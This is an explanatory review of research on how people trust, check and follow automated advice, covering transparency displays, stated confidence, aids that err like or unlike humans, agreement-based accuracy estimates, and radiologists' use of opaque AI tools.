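In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues gave 193 people, mostly students, 120 missions each. About half saw a medium-transparency display, roughly equivalent to Level 2, and the others saw a high-transparency display that added the storm symbols and the sums. The researchers left out Level 1 because it had consistently produced poor results in earlier work.

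They also varied the aid's reliability. It was right on 65 per cent of missions for some participants and on 90 per cent for others. It counted as right only if it recommended the better vehicle and made no mistake in its calculations. Some of its mistakes were too small to change the recommendation, so even the less reliable aid chose the better vehicle more than 65 per cent of the time.

Participants had up to a minute to choose a plan and say whether the aid's information was accurate. After each mission they learned whether they and the aid had been right. The main results were:

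| | Medium display | High display | 65% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hit rate** | 88% | 94% | 88% | 93% |
| **Time for a correct decision** | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds | 17.2 seconds | 14.3 seconds |
| **Workload (0 to 100)** | 57.6 | 53.0 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| **Trust (1 to 5)** | No significant difference | No significant difference | 2.30 | 3.14 |
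| **Wrong advice rejected** | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The high display made people faster even though it showed more. Gegoff and colleagues think this was because it used symbols and graphs, whereas other studies had typically used text. The display did not change how much people trusted the aid, but the aid's reliability did, by 0.84 points on a five-point scale. Part of that difference may come from the instructions, since the researchers told one group that the aid was "highly reliable" and the other that it was "only reasonably reliable".

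With the medium display, people had a lower hit rate when they used the less reliable aid, but with the high display, the aid's reliability made no significant difference. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency prevented the disuse that an unreliable aid usually causes.

This is hard to establish from the published hit rates, because a hit required the participant to accept a correct plan and to judge correctly whether the aid's information was accurate. Someone who sent the right vehicle but wrongly reported an error in the calculations did not score a hit, although she had taken the advice. The high display showed the calculations, so it would have helped people with the second judgement even if it had no effect on which plan they chose.

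The results for wrong advice were less encouraging. When the aid was 90 per cent reliable, people rejected 65 per cent of its wrong recommendations with the high display and 67 per cent with the medium one. Those who used the high display with the poorer aid rejected 76 per cent. This may mean that people used the extra detail to find mistakes only when they expected them. But the evidence is weak, because the test of whether the display's effect depended on reliability was not significant (p = .12), and the better aid made calculation errors on only 12 missions per person, not all of which led to a wrong recommendation.

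Gegoff and colleagues suggest that participants checked the better aid less carefully, which is sensible when a system is usually right. They did not record where participants looked, so they could not tell whether participants had ignored the calculations or read them and missed the mistake.

### More trust, but no more errors caught

Two members of the same team ran a similar experiment with another colleague (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*). They gave 131 students an aid that recommended the right vehicle on 75 per cent of missions. Each student completed 100 missions with a low-transparency display, which showed little more than the plan and the priorities, and 100 with a high-transparency display.

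Students accepted 91 per cent of the right advice with the high display and 86 per cent with the low one. They rejected almost the same share of the wrong advice, 73 per cent with the high display and 72 with the low. With the high display, they were also about a second faster and reported slightly less workload, and their average trust was 2.60 out of 5, up from 2.41.

To separate good judgement from a general willingness to agree, Tatasciore and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

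*d′* = *z*(right advice accepted) − *z*(wrong advice accepted)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(right advice accepted) + *z*(wrong advice accepted)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means a person is better at telling right advice from wrong, and a more negative *c* means they are more willing to accept advice, whether right or wrong.

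With the high display, students became better at telling right advice from wrong (*d′* rose from 1.81 to 2.15) and more inclined to agree with the aid (*c* moved from −0.25 to −0.39). Both changes led them to accept more of the right advice. The first change also helped them reject wrong advice, but the second made them more likely to accept it. These effects roughly cancelled out, so students caught no more of the aid's mistakes.

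The recommendations were right in 75 of every 100 missions, so these rates mean about 82.5 correct decisions per 100 with the low display and 86.5 with the high one. During practice, before they had any aid, the students chose the right vehicle about 83 per cent of the time. They probably improved after that, but the comparison suggests that an aid that showed little of its reasoning helped them little.

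### Why stating confidence did not help

About half the students also saw how confident the aid was. It was "highly" confident on half the missions, where it was right 90 per cent of the time, and "somewhat" confident on the rest, where it was right 60 per cent of the time. The researchers had explained these percentages beforehand.

Students used this information, but it did not improve their results overall. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice (74 per cent, compared with 64 per cent when it was highly confident). They also accepted less of its correct advice (87 per cent, compared with 91), which offset the gain.

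An operator can learn from a statement of confidence that a mistake is more likely, but not where it is. Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that a warning would send people to the calculations to look for the error. If it had, confidence information should have helped more with the high-transparency display than with the low-transparency one, but it did not.

They contrast this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which a similar display made pilots less likely to follow wrong advice about ice on their aircraft. In that study, low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so a pilot could do well by rejecting all of it, as some reported doing. The students would have done badly with the same rule, because most of the advice they rejected would have been right.

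### Why trust rose in one experiment and not the other

Tatasciore and colleagues describe their trust result as consistent with the 2023 experiment, but Gegoff and colleagues had found no effect of transparency on trust. The most obvious explanation is that the experiments compared different levels of transparency. In 2023, participants who saw less could still see which vehicle the aid rated better on each measure and the aid's final scores. The low-transparency display in 2024 hid both. People may trust an aid somewhat more once they can see reasons for its recommendation, but gain little further trust from seeing the arithmetic.

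The 2024 experiment was also better at detecting small changes because each student rated both displays, so differences between trusting and suspicious people did not obscure the result. In 2023 each person saw only one display, and ratings varied enough that a difference of 0.19 points, the size of the 2024 effect, would have fallen just short of statistical significance. However, students who rated both displays could guess which one the researchers expected them to prefer.

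Participants in the 2023 experiment also had to look for errors on every mission. A display that makes errors easier to see might both raise and lower trust, and the two effects could cancel out, though neither experiment tested this.

Eloy and colleagues found that transparency and reliability both affected trust in a computer agent that worked with pairs of students to place crime-prevention resources around Denver. Hussein and colleagues used aids that were 70 or 90 per cent reliable in their drone-swarm experiment, where transparency led people to reject more wrong recommendations. According to the summary by Gegoff and colleagues, transparency and reliability both raised trust, but people also accepted more advice from the more reliable aid without checking it, including wrong advice.

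Hussein and colleagues' result shows that transparency can help people catch errors, though it did not in the 2023 or 2024 studies. But Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 vehicle experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people who saw more of the reasoning rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling right advice from wrong.

### When the extra information is one more thing to watch

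*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) systematically reviews 17 experiments, about half of them military. It found that transparency had promising effects on situation awareness and performance when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it and could step in. The evidence was weaker for people who only watched. Transparency increased workload in just two experiments. The review did not cover trust, and 12 of the experiments used people who were not experts in the task.

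One exception involved licensed nuclear operators, whom Skraaning and Jamieson studied in three experiments in a simulated control room. When the screens showed the automation's activity beside the pump or valve it controlled, operators responded faster to faults. In another experiment, an automated agent ran the start-up of the whole plant and reported its activities on separate displays. Operators noticed fewer unusual readings when they had these displays. They may have spent time reading about the automation instead of watching the plant.

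The US Army tested a separate panel of this kind on 24 of its aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had them do four cockpit-like tasks at once, such as tuning a radio and balancing fuel tanks. Automation could take over a task when a computer model estimated that the aviator was overloaded. The transparent display included a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds for taking over, which the opaque display omitted. The researchers also varied whether the automation took over by itself or only suggested doing so.

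The panel did not significantly affect a combined measure of trust (p = .098), but letting aviators decide when to hand over a task did (p = .002). The measure combined questionnaire answers with how much aviators used the automation and how long they watched it work. When the researchers analysed these parts separately, the only significant difference was that aviators spent less time watching the fuel task while it was automated if they had chosen to hand it over. Their questionnaire answers did not differ significantly, so the choice may have changed where they looked more than what they thought of the automation.

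Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays for normal operations, on the grounds that the panel raised workload, made multitasking less efficient and left aviators less able to predict what would happen next. Some of their published averages point the other way:

| | Opaque display | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| **Multitasking efficiency** | 0.62 and 0.64 | 0.76 and 0.83 |
| **Predicting what comes next (0 to 1)** | 0.21 and 0.36 | 0.72 and 0.54 |
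| **Understanding the current situation (0 to 1)** | 0.70 and 0.85 | 0.57 and 0.82 |

The first figure in each cell is for automation that took over by itself, and the second is for automation that asked first. Higher scores are better. Unless the table contains a mistake, pilots with the panel were better at multitasking and prediction, and worse only at understanding the current situation. They rated their workload about the same with or without it. The study therefore provides little reason to hide information from pilots, but it also provides no evidence that showing it increases their trust.

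The panel also showed why the automation took over a task, but not how well it would perform it. An aviator who knew that her estimated workload had crossed a threshold still had no way to tell whether the automation would tune the radio correctly.

### Trust and the decision to comply

If people complied with advice mainly because they trusted its source, a display that left trust unchanged could do little to change their decisions. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) measured the link between trust and compliance in two experiments on steering a ship away from a collision. An aid recommended turning left or right, and students could comply or choose their own course. Afterwards they rated their trust in the aid.

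Students who trusted the aid more also complied with it more. The correlation was 0.45 among the 72 students in the first experiment. Among the 56 in the second, it was 0.59 for those who saw how confident the aid was and 0.67 for those who did not. Squaring these correlations shows that trust accounts for between 20 and 45 per cent of the variation in compliance. Pharmer and colleagues call the relationship relatively weak, though 0.67 is fairly strong for a link between a questionnaire and behaviour. As in the experiment on car prices, participants rated their trust after the task, so their behaviour may have influenced their ratings.

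Showing students the aid's confidence ratings changed neither their trust nor their compliance, much as in the vehicle experiment. The ratings were also misleading. On the easiest problems, the aid never made a mistake but reported only 75 to 80 per cent confidence. On the hardest, it reported 65 to 69 per cent confidence and was wrong 41 per cent of the time. Students complied less on harder problems whether or not they saw the ratings.

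They also complied less when the advice broke a rule they had learned. The researchers had taught them to turn right and pass behind the other ship, but a left turn was sometimes better. In the first experiment, students followed 82 per cent of correct advice to turn right and 61 per cent of correct advice to turn left. In an earlier study with the same task, students had followed only 48 per cent of the advice to turn left.

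Pharmer and colleagues credit the improvement to their instructions, which told students that the aid took the rule into account. When the aid breaks the rule, a student who knows this can assume there was a reason, and may be less likely to think the aid ignored the rule. But the researchers had also changed the aid, which had previously ignored the rule, so the students may have been responding to better advice. A fair test would give two groups the same aid and tell only one group that it takes the rule into account.

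The vehicle experiments suggest that hiding a system's reasoning harms people's decisions more than their trust. Operators who saw less of the reasoning took longer and made less use of good advice, even in 2023, when their trust was no lower. Transparency did raise trust in 2024, but by less than a quarter of the difference that reliability had made the year before. A designer who relied on a trust questionnaire could easily miss the harm an opaque display does to decisions.

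That loss came mostly from disuse of the aid. Operators with the fuller displays in the 2023 and 2024 studies still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice, although they had all the information they needed to reject it. For example, the storm on the map added 14 minutes but the aid's graph showed 10, and operators had to compare the two to catch the error.

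## Equally accurate advisers that make different mistakes

The vehicle operators could check an aid's sums against the map, but people who use predictions often have no similar check. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a program was right about a borrower, and she will never find out if she turns the borrower down. She may instead judge the program by how often it agrees with her.

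Two programs that are right equally often can be wrong about different cases. One might fail on cases that most people also get wrong, and another on cases that most people find easy. The second program offers more complementarity, meaning that it and its user err on different cases and could do better together than either could alone. But it also contradicts its user more often, and its mistakes look more foolish.

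### Aids that err like people, or unlike them

Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) studied this with 901 people online in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*. The three tasks were to judge whether a person in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would commit a new crime within two years, and whether someone on a speed date wanted to see their date again.

The researchers first asked 305 people to answer 50 questions on one of the tasks without advice, to find out which questions people tended to get wrong. They then built artificial aids by reversing some of the correct answers. A human-like aid was wrong on the questions people most often missed. A reverse aid was wrong on the questions people most often got right, and a random aid was wrong on questions picked by chance.

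Two of the defendants show the difference. A 27-year-old man with 3 previous crimes was charged with domestic violence, and a 34-year-old woman with 12 was charged with possessing cocaine. Of the people who judged them, 89 per cent predicted that the man would reoffend and 94 per cent predicted that the woman would, but only the woman did. The human-like aid predicted that both would reoffend, so it made the same mistake about the man as most people did. The reverse aid predicted that neither would, so it was wrong about the woman, a mistake that few people made.

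Within each task, the three kinds of aid were equally accurate. In one version, they were as accurate as the majority vote of the people who had answered without advice, which was right on 76 per cent of the photographs, 64 per cent of the dates and 60 per cent of the defendants. In the other version, they were 84 per cent accurate on every task.

Another 596 people then worked with one aid each. The researchers told them at the start how accurate it was. On every question, participants gave their own answer, saw the aid's answer and gave a final one. The first 25 questions were practice, and participants learned after each whether they and the aid had been right. On the next 25 they received no feedback, but they earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. After each half, they estimated how many questions the aid had got right and rated how useful and predictable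 it was.

| | Human-like aid | Random aid | Reverse aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimated accuracy** | 74% | 72% | 68% |
| **Usefulness (−2 to 2)** | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| **Predictability (−2 to 2)** | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| **Contradicted the person's first answer** | 26% | 44% | 57% |
| **Contradicting advice that people followed** | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| **Rise in agreement after advice** | 10 points | 13 points | 14 points |

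The human-like and reverse aids differed significantly on every row (p < .001). People thought the human-like aid was about 6 percentage points more accurate than the reverse aid. The true average across all the versions was about 75 per cent, so people were nearly right about the human-like aid and underrated the reverse aid. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had expected something like this because the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had suggested that people will accept a machine's mistakes if a human might make them, but not if they seem absurd.

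When an aid contradicted them, people were 17 percentage points more likely to accept its answer if it was the human-like aid than if it was the reverse one. But the reverse aid contradicted them more than twice as often, so it changed more answers in total. Designers might therefore prefer a human-like aid if they want people to follow a particular piece of advice, and a reverse aid if they want to change as many answers as possible.

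The 17-point gap is weaker evidence about trust than it seems. The reverse aid made its mistakes on easy questions, so people often disagreed with it when they felt sure of themselves. People who disagreed with the human-like aid were usually disagreeing with most other people too, and may have been guessing. *Why not both?* (2023) found that people's confidence in their own answers affected how often they agreed with a model or switched to its answer, and questioned whether either measure captures trust. Some of the gap may therefore come from which questions people and the aid disagreed on, rather than from what people had learned about the aid during practice.

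### How agreement becomes evidence

People who rarely learn the right answer have a good reason to pay attention to disagreement. Air traffic controllers preferred their own solutions to a colleague's even though both were safe, but when two answers to a yes-or-no question disagree, one of them is wrong. People usually think the answer they have just given is probably right, so each contradiction looks like a likely mistake by the adviser, and these apparent mistakes add up over many questions.

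Suppose the loan officer predicts whether borrowers will repay. She is right with probability *p* and the program is right with probability *q*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the program is no more likely to be wrong on the loans she misjudges than on the others, their errors are independent, and the share of loans on which they agree is:

*a* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Multiplying this out gives *a* = (1 − *p*) + *q*(2*p* − 1), so:

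*q* = (*a* − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1)

If the officer knows her own accuracy and counts how often she and the program agree, she can work out the program's accuracy without seeing whether any loans are repaid.

If she is right 80 per cent of the time and the program 90 per cent, they agree on 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 of the loans. She can then recover the program's true accuracy by calculating (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9. If she had treated every disagreement as the program's mistake, she would have put its accuracy at 74 per cent. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, use the same formula for agreement and point out that a simple count of agreements underrates any adviser, because some of the disagreements are the judge's own errors.

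The calculation goes wrong if the errors are not independent. Suppose the officer and the program judge 100 loans. She still gets 20 wrong and the program gets 10 wrong, but which 10 depends on the program:

| Program | Both right | Only she is right | Only the program is right | Both wrong | Agreement | Accuracy she infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent errors** | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 | 74% | 90% |
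| **Errs only where she errs** | 80 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 90% | 100% |
| **Errs only where she is right** | 70 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 70% | 83% |

All three programs are right on 90 loans, but the one that shares her errors looks perfect, while the one that never shares them looks only slightly better than she is.

For the program that shares her errors, the formula gives an impossible 117 per cent, which a careful officer could take as a warning. An adviser with independent errors cannot agree more than 80 per cent of the time with someone who is right 80 per cent of the time. If they agree on 90 per cent of cases, either their mistakes overlap or she is better than she thinks. She would get no such warning about the reverse program, because 83 per cent is believable.

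She can also go wrong by overestimating her own accuracy, which leads to disuse. If she believes she is right 95 per cent of the time, she will rate the independent program at (0.74 − 0.05) / 0.9, or 77 per cent. She will then think she is much better than the program and overrule it whenever they disagree. In every 100 cases, this avoids 8 of the program's mistakes but rejects 18 of its correct answers, so she gets 80 right when she could have got 90 by copying it.

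Agreement is also less informative when the questions are hard for her. If she is guessing, *p* is 0.5 and the formula divides by zero. She will agree with an independent program half the time, however accurate it is.

In real tasks, people and machines often find the same cases difficult. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people classifying images that a model had mislabelled did about as well as chance when they had not seen the model's answer, and worse than chance when they had. A program that agrees with its user most of the time may therefore deserve less trust than the agreement suggests.

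### People trust advisers who agree with them

People can use agreement as evidence without doing this algebra. Pescetelli and Yeung ran three experiments in which participants glimpsed two boxes of dots, then said which contained more and how sure they were. A virtual adviser with a photograph and a recorded voice then gave an opinion, and participants could revise their answer. About half the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, while the others got no feedback on individual answers. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that people were right about 71 per cent of the time before advice.

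In the first experiment (46 people), the advisers' errors were independent of the participants'. Even participants who got no feedback were more influenced by advisers who were right 80 per cent of the time than by those who were right 60 per cent. They also gave the more accurate advisers higher trust ratings, though this difference was not quite significant (p = .07).

The second experiment (another 46 people) separated accuracy from agreement. The two most revealing advisers were these:

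| | Accurate but often disagreed | Inaccurate but often agreed |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 80% | 60% |
| **Agreement with the participant overall** | 60% | 80% |
| **Agreement when the participant was right** | 79% | 79% |
| **Agreement when the participant was wrong** | 17% | 83% |

The advisers differed only on the questions that participants got wrong, where the accurate adviser usually disagreed with them and the inaccurate one usually agreed. Participants should have become slightly less confident in their answers when the inaccurate adviser agreed, since it agreed a little more often when they were wrong.

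Without feedback, people gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often (p < .001), and there was no sign that the ratings depended on accuracy. With feedback, the ratings depended most on accuracy, but people still trusted advisers who agreed with them somewhat more (p = .02).

Participants without feedback behaved a little more sensibly than their ratings suggest. Accurate advisers changed their confidence somewhat more than inaccurate ones did, although the evidence was borderline (p = .05). Pescetelli and Yeung think people give more weight to agreement when they feel sure. A participant who is 80 per cent sure should give a dissenting adviser a 20 per cent chance of being right, while one who is 55 per cent sure should give it 45 per cent. Since people are usually right more often when they feel sure, weighting agreement by confidence lets them learn more about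 an adviser's accuracy than they could by just counting agreements.

It also favours advisers who share a person's confident mistakes. In the third experiment, three advisers were each right 70 per cent of the time and agreed with participants 58 per cent of the time. When a participant's first answer was right, one adviser agreed more often if the participant had been confident, another agreed more often if the participant had been unsure, and the third agreed equally often in both cases.

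People who got no feedback gave the highest trust ratings to the adviser that supported their confident answers, although its rating was significantly higher only than the neutral adviser's. People who got feedback gave that adviser the lowest ratings, significantly below those of the adviser that supported them when they were unsure. The latter was the most useful of the three, because people who are already sure gain little from hearing that they are right.

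### The same test with machine learning models

These advisers had human faces and voices, so the results might not apply to machines. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) tested machine advice with the speed-dating task and avoided the problem of people disagreeing with different aids on different questions.

In the first experiment, 301 people made 20 predictions that most people feel sure about. The model agreed with the usual human answer on 40, 70 or 100 per cent of these questions, depending on the group. It was right on 70 per cent in every group, and no participant learned how accurate it had been. Everyone then answered the same 10 harder questions with the same advice, so any difference in reliance on these questions had to come from their earlier experience.

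People who had seen the model agree on every question switched to its answers more often than people who had seen it agree on 40 per cent (p = .004), a difference of about half a standard deviation. They also thought the model was more accurate and trusted it more. The pattern was similar whether the model's later advice was right or wrong, so agreement seems to have made people more willing to follow the model without making them better at judging its advice.

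The second experiment (466 people) was similar, but after the first 20 questions participants learned that the model had been right on either 50 or 80 per cent of them. Once they knew this, the model's accuracy significantly affected their reliance, but the amount of agreement no longer did.

If anything, people who learned that the model was 80 per cent accurate relied on it slightly less when it had agreed with them more often, although that difference was not significant. The agreement formula helps to explain why. If a person knows the model's accuracy, she can use the formula to work out her own:

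*p* = (*a* − (1 − *q*)) / (2*q* − 1)

If a person agrees with an 80 per cent accurate model 80 per cent of the time, that implies she is always right, while 50 per cent agreement implies she is guessing. Someone who keeps disagreeing with a good model therefore has more reason to defer to it. Lu and Yin similarly suggest that people doubted their own ability when a model that often contradicted them turned out to be accurate.

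This result seems to conflict with the experiment on human-like and reverse aids, in which people knew the aid's accuracy and still preferred the one that made mistakes like theirs. This may be partly because opinions and behaviour respond differently. People who learned that Lu and Yin's model was 80 per cent accurate still rated it as more competent and reliable if it had agreed with them more, but they did not rely on it more. The participants in the other experiment had also seen, question by question, which mistakes the aid made. People who know a program's overall score might stop counting every disagreement against it but still be unwilling to overlook a mistake they find absurd.

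A third experiment by Lu and Yin suggests that people also compare the model with themselves. People relied on the model less after disagreeing with it on questions they felt sure about, but only if they had also felt sure about the questions on which they and the model agreed. People who had felt unsure about those questions thought the model was less accurate, but they thought they were less accurate themselves too. Lu and Yin had to leave out 94 of the 402 participants to make the groups comparable, so this finding is less secure.

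Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, found that how often an algorithm agreed with people had little effect on how much they relied on it. Their 493 participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. The researchers picked 10 hard cases for each person and switched between two real models so that the advice matched the person's own answer on 1, 5 or 9 of them. People who had seen more agreement did not consistently follow the advice more on a later set of cases. The few signs of an effect came from comparing people who had seen 5 matches with people who had seen 1, among those who had not learned the outcomes.

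This may be because a model's agreement with participants on hard cases was very weak evidence of its quality, since participants got only 45 per cent of those cases right. The researchers had also told everyone that the models' probabilities were well calibrated, which gave people another reason to ignore agreement. Many online workers were also not paying attention, and Fogliato and colleagues excluded 43 per cent of the online workers for failing checks.

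Agreement with the advice did raise participants' confidence in themselves, but only among those who did not learn the outcomes. In that group, people whose answers matched the advice on 5 hard cases rated their confidence 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than people with 1 match. They had little reason to be more confident, since they were often wrong on these cases.

### What similarity costs

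A program that shares its user's mistakes may be easy to trust, but it can correct fewer of them. In the loan example, if the officer settled every disagreement correctly, she could get 98 of the 100 loans right with the independent program. With the program that errs only where she errs, she could get only 90 right, because both are wrong on the other 10 and no disagreement alerts her. With the reverse program, she could get all 100 right, because at least one of them is right every time.

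She can only reach these figures if she knows which of the two to believe:

| How she settles disagreements | Independent errors | Shares her errors | Reverse errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always correctly** | 98 | 90 | 100 |
| **By following the program** | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| **By tossing a coin** | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| **By keeping her own answer** | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| **Always wrongly** | 72 | 80 | 70 |

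If the program shares her errors, she can do no better than copy it. She can do better than copying the reverse program, but only if she settles more than 20 of their 30 disagreements correctly. If she settles fewer than 20 correctly, she would do better to follow it every time. The worst possible outcome also comes from using the reverse program, so a designer who doubts that users can tell good advice from bad has some reason to choose the program that shares their errors.

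When the reverse program agrees with her, both are always right, but when the program that shares her errors agrees with her, both are wrong on one loan in nine. She is least likely to look for these mistakes.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people's final answers were slightly more accurate with the reverse aid than with the human-like one, though the difference was only just significant (p < .05). Their published averages imply that advice raised accuracy from about 63 per cent to about 69 with the human-like aid and 72 with the reverse aid. By the same calculation, the best possible results were about 82 and 98 per cent, so people fell much further short of the best possible result with the reverse aid.

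The researchers also looked separately at right and wrong advice that contradicted people's first answers:

| | Human-like aid | Random aid | Reverse aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right advice followed** | 47% | 37% | 36% |
| **Wrong advice followed** | 34% | 21% | 12% |

People who used the reverse aid rejected more good advice than those who used the human-like aid, but accepted much less bad advice.

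Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence that the type of error helped people tell good advice from bad, but their figures look more favourable to the reverse aid. People followed right advice more often than wrong advice by 23 percentage points with the reverse aid, 16 with the random aid and 13 with the human-like aid. The difference between the reverse and random aids was statistically significant.

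The likely reason is that the reverse aid made its mistakes on easy questions. Those mistakes made it look foolish, but most people already knew the answers and could reject the advice. The human-like aid made its mistakes on questions that confused people anyway, so the few participants who had got them right were more easily talked out of their answers.

This protection depends on people answering the easy questions for themselves. In the experiment, everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. A busy loan officer who reads the program's recommendation first and skims the cases that look routine might miss the mistakes that a reverse program makes. The researchers also built the most extreme aids they could, and point out that real programs would probably differ less. Their participants were members of the public, who may react to odd mistakes differently from professionals.

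### Fitting the program's confidence to the user's

Designers could change the confidence a program reports without changing its answers. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested this with 703 people who played an online card game with help from an AI model. The researchers varied how closely the model's confidence aligned with players' confidence in their own predictions. Players made better decisions when the two were more closely aligned.

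The researchers also adjusted the model's confidence so that it would be accurate at each level of the players' own confidence, a property called multicalibration. This improved the alignment and the players' decisions.

The loan officer example illustrates why this might help. Suppose the program gives each of 100 borrowers a 70 per cent chance of repaying, and 70 of them repay. Its figure is accurate on average. But the officer expected 50 of the borrowers to repay, and 45 did. She expected the other 50 to default, and 25 of those repaid. So 70 per cent was too low for the first group and too high for the second. An adjusted program would report 90 per cent for the first group and 50 per cent for the second.

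Such a program would take account of her judgement without learning to repeat her mistakes. But she would have to tell it her opinion, honestly and consistently, before it gave its figure.

*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, perfect alignment between the user's confidence and the program's makes learning the best decision policy more efficient. In this example, the policy would be a rule for when to approve a loan, given the officer's confidence and the program's. The proof assumes perfect alignment, which real users and programs are unlikely to achieve.

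People's confidence also changes when they work with a machine. In a randomised experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues (*As Confidence Aligns*, 2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's confidence, and that the change could last after the AI was gone. A program fitted to an officer's confidence at the start of the year might therefore need refitting a few months later.

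The change could also distort how she judges other advisers. If working with a highly confident program raised her belief in her own accuracy from 80 to 95 per cent, she would start to underrate an independent program that is right 90 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues found that confidence shifted less when people learned immediately whether each decision was correct. A loan officer, unlike a card player, may have to wait years for that feedback.

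## Radiologists and warehouse packers at work

Like the loan officer, a radiologist may never find out whether a program that disagreed with her was right. She also has other patients waiting and is responsible for what happens to them. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied how radiologists at a large American teaching hospital used AI tools under these conditions. Over ten months from January 2019, the researchers watched 40 radiologists in three departments for more than 500 hours. They took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews.

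### Three tools that gave no reasons

Each of the three departments had its own tool. All three used neural networks and had performed well in published research, and none explained its results. The radiologists formed their own opinions before looking at the tool's results.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the doctor examined** | A CT scan, which shows the chest in thin slices | A mammogram, with X-ray views of each breast from the side and above | One X-ray of a child's hand and wrist |
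| **What the tool added** | Circles around possible nodules, small spots that can be cancerous | Symbols on places it classified as malignant | An age in years and months, and a verdict of normal or abnormal |
| **Published performance** | Similar to radiologists | Similar to radiologists | Same verdict as radiologists in over 95% of test cases |
| **Effect on final diagnoses** | Doctors regularly took it into account | Doctors mostly ignored it | Doctors rarely changed their minds |

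Doctors estimate a child's bone age when growth or puberty is delayed. They compare the child's X-ray with a textbook of standard images, one for each year of age, and use the result to help decide whether to prescribe growth hormone.

In all three departments, the tool disagreed with the doctor in most of the cases the researchers saw. The cancer tools sometimes did not mark places the doctor thought suspicious, but more often marked places the doctor had thought normal. The bone-age tool roughly agreed with the doctor in only about a third of cases.

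The tool's 95 per cent agreement in published tests was on verdicts of normal or abnormal, which can match even when bone-age estimates differ. If a doctor puts a nine-year-old's bone age at 8 and the tool estimates 9 years 10 months, both results may still count as normal. Some of the disagreements that troubled the radiologists may therefore have made no difference to treatment.

Doctors became less certain when the tool's result differed from theirs, because they couldn't see how the tool had reached it. A breast radiologist compared flecks of calcium that the tool had marked with others it hadn't marked and said, "They all look identical to me." Some of the doctors assessing bone age began to wonder whether they were misreading the X-rays.

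### How the lung radiologists checked the tool

When the tool circled something a lung radiologist had passed over, she zoomed in, changed the contrast, scrolled through the neighbouring slices and looked at the patient's earlier scans. A blood vessel continues from one slice to the next, while a nodule stops abruptly. A doctor could therefore often work out what was inside a circle without knowing why the tool had drawn it.

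The software circled three places that one radiologist had not flagged. He examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another radiologist decided that both of the unexpected places the software had marked were normal bone. When the software failed to load for a third, she messaged and then phoned the technician, and worked on another patient's scan while she waited.

Lebovitz and colleagues call this checking "AI interrogation", though the doctors mostly examined the scan rather than the tool. They found out whether the tool was right about a particular spot, but still could not see how it had reached its conclusion. In Lee and See's terms, they gained evidence about performance rather than process.

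Being able to check may also explain why the lung radiologists valued a tool that usually disagreed with them. In the experiments on agreement, people who got no feedback tended to trust advisers who agreed with them. But the radiologists got a kind of feedback each time they looked at a scan again. They couldn't be sure the patient had cancer, but they could see when they had missed a nodule. One said the tool occasionally picked up something real that she had looked at and ignored, which made her want to keep using it.

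### What happened in the other two departments

The breast radiologists each saw more than 100 patients on a typical day and averaged under three minutes per case. They glanced at the tool's extra marks and usually dismissed them as false alarms. They kept their own suspicions when the tool marked nothing. One explained that she could not call off a biopsy just because the software had classed an area as normal. When a mark is missing, a doctor also has nothing new to examine.

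The bone-age radiologists had looked forward to using their tool because they thought computers would be good at matching images. But when one of them estimated a boy's bone age at between 8 and 9 and the tool's estimate was close to 10, she could only recheck the same X-ray and textbook. She found nothing new and kept her own answer.

Lebovitz and colleagues say that doctors who did not investigate the tool's results either ignored them or accepted them without much thought. Nearly all of the paper's examples are of doctors ignoring the tool.

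### Opacity and the other causes

All three tools were opaque, so opacity alone cannot explain why only one department used its tool. The researchers suggest that time, the tool's value and the doctors' ways of checking it also mattered.

Lack of time also cannot fully explain the differences between the departments. Time was shortest in the breast department. If the tool put one unnecessary mark on each of 100 mammograms a day, and each mark took 30 seconds to check, a radiologist would lose 50 minutes. But the lung radiologists were under pressure too, and they still checked. The bone-age doctors made only seven or eight of these assessments a day, among 40 to 50 other diagnoses, and they rarely changed their minds.

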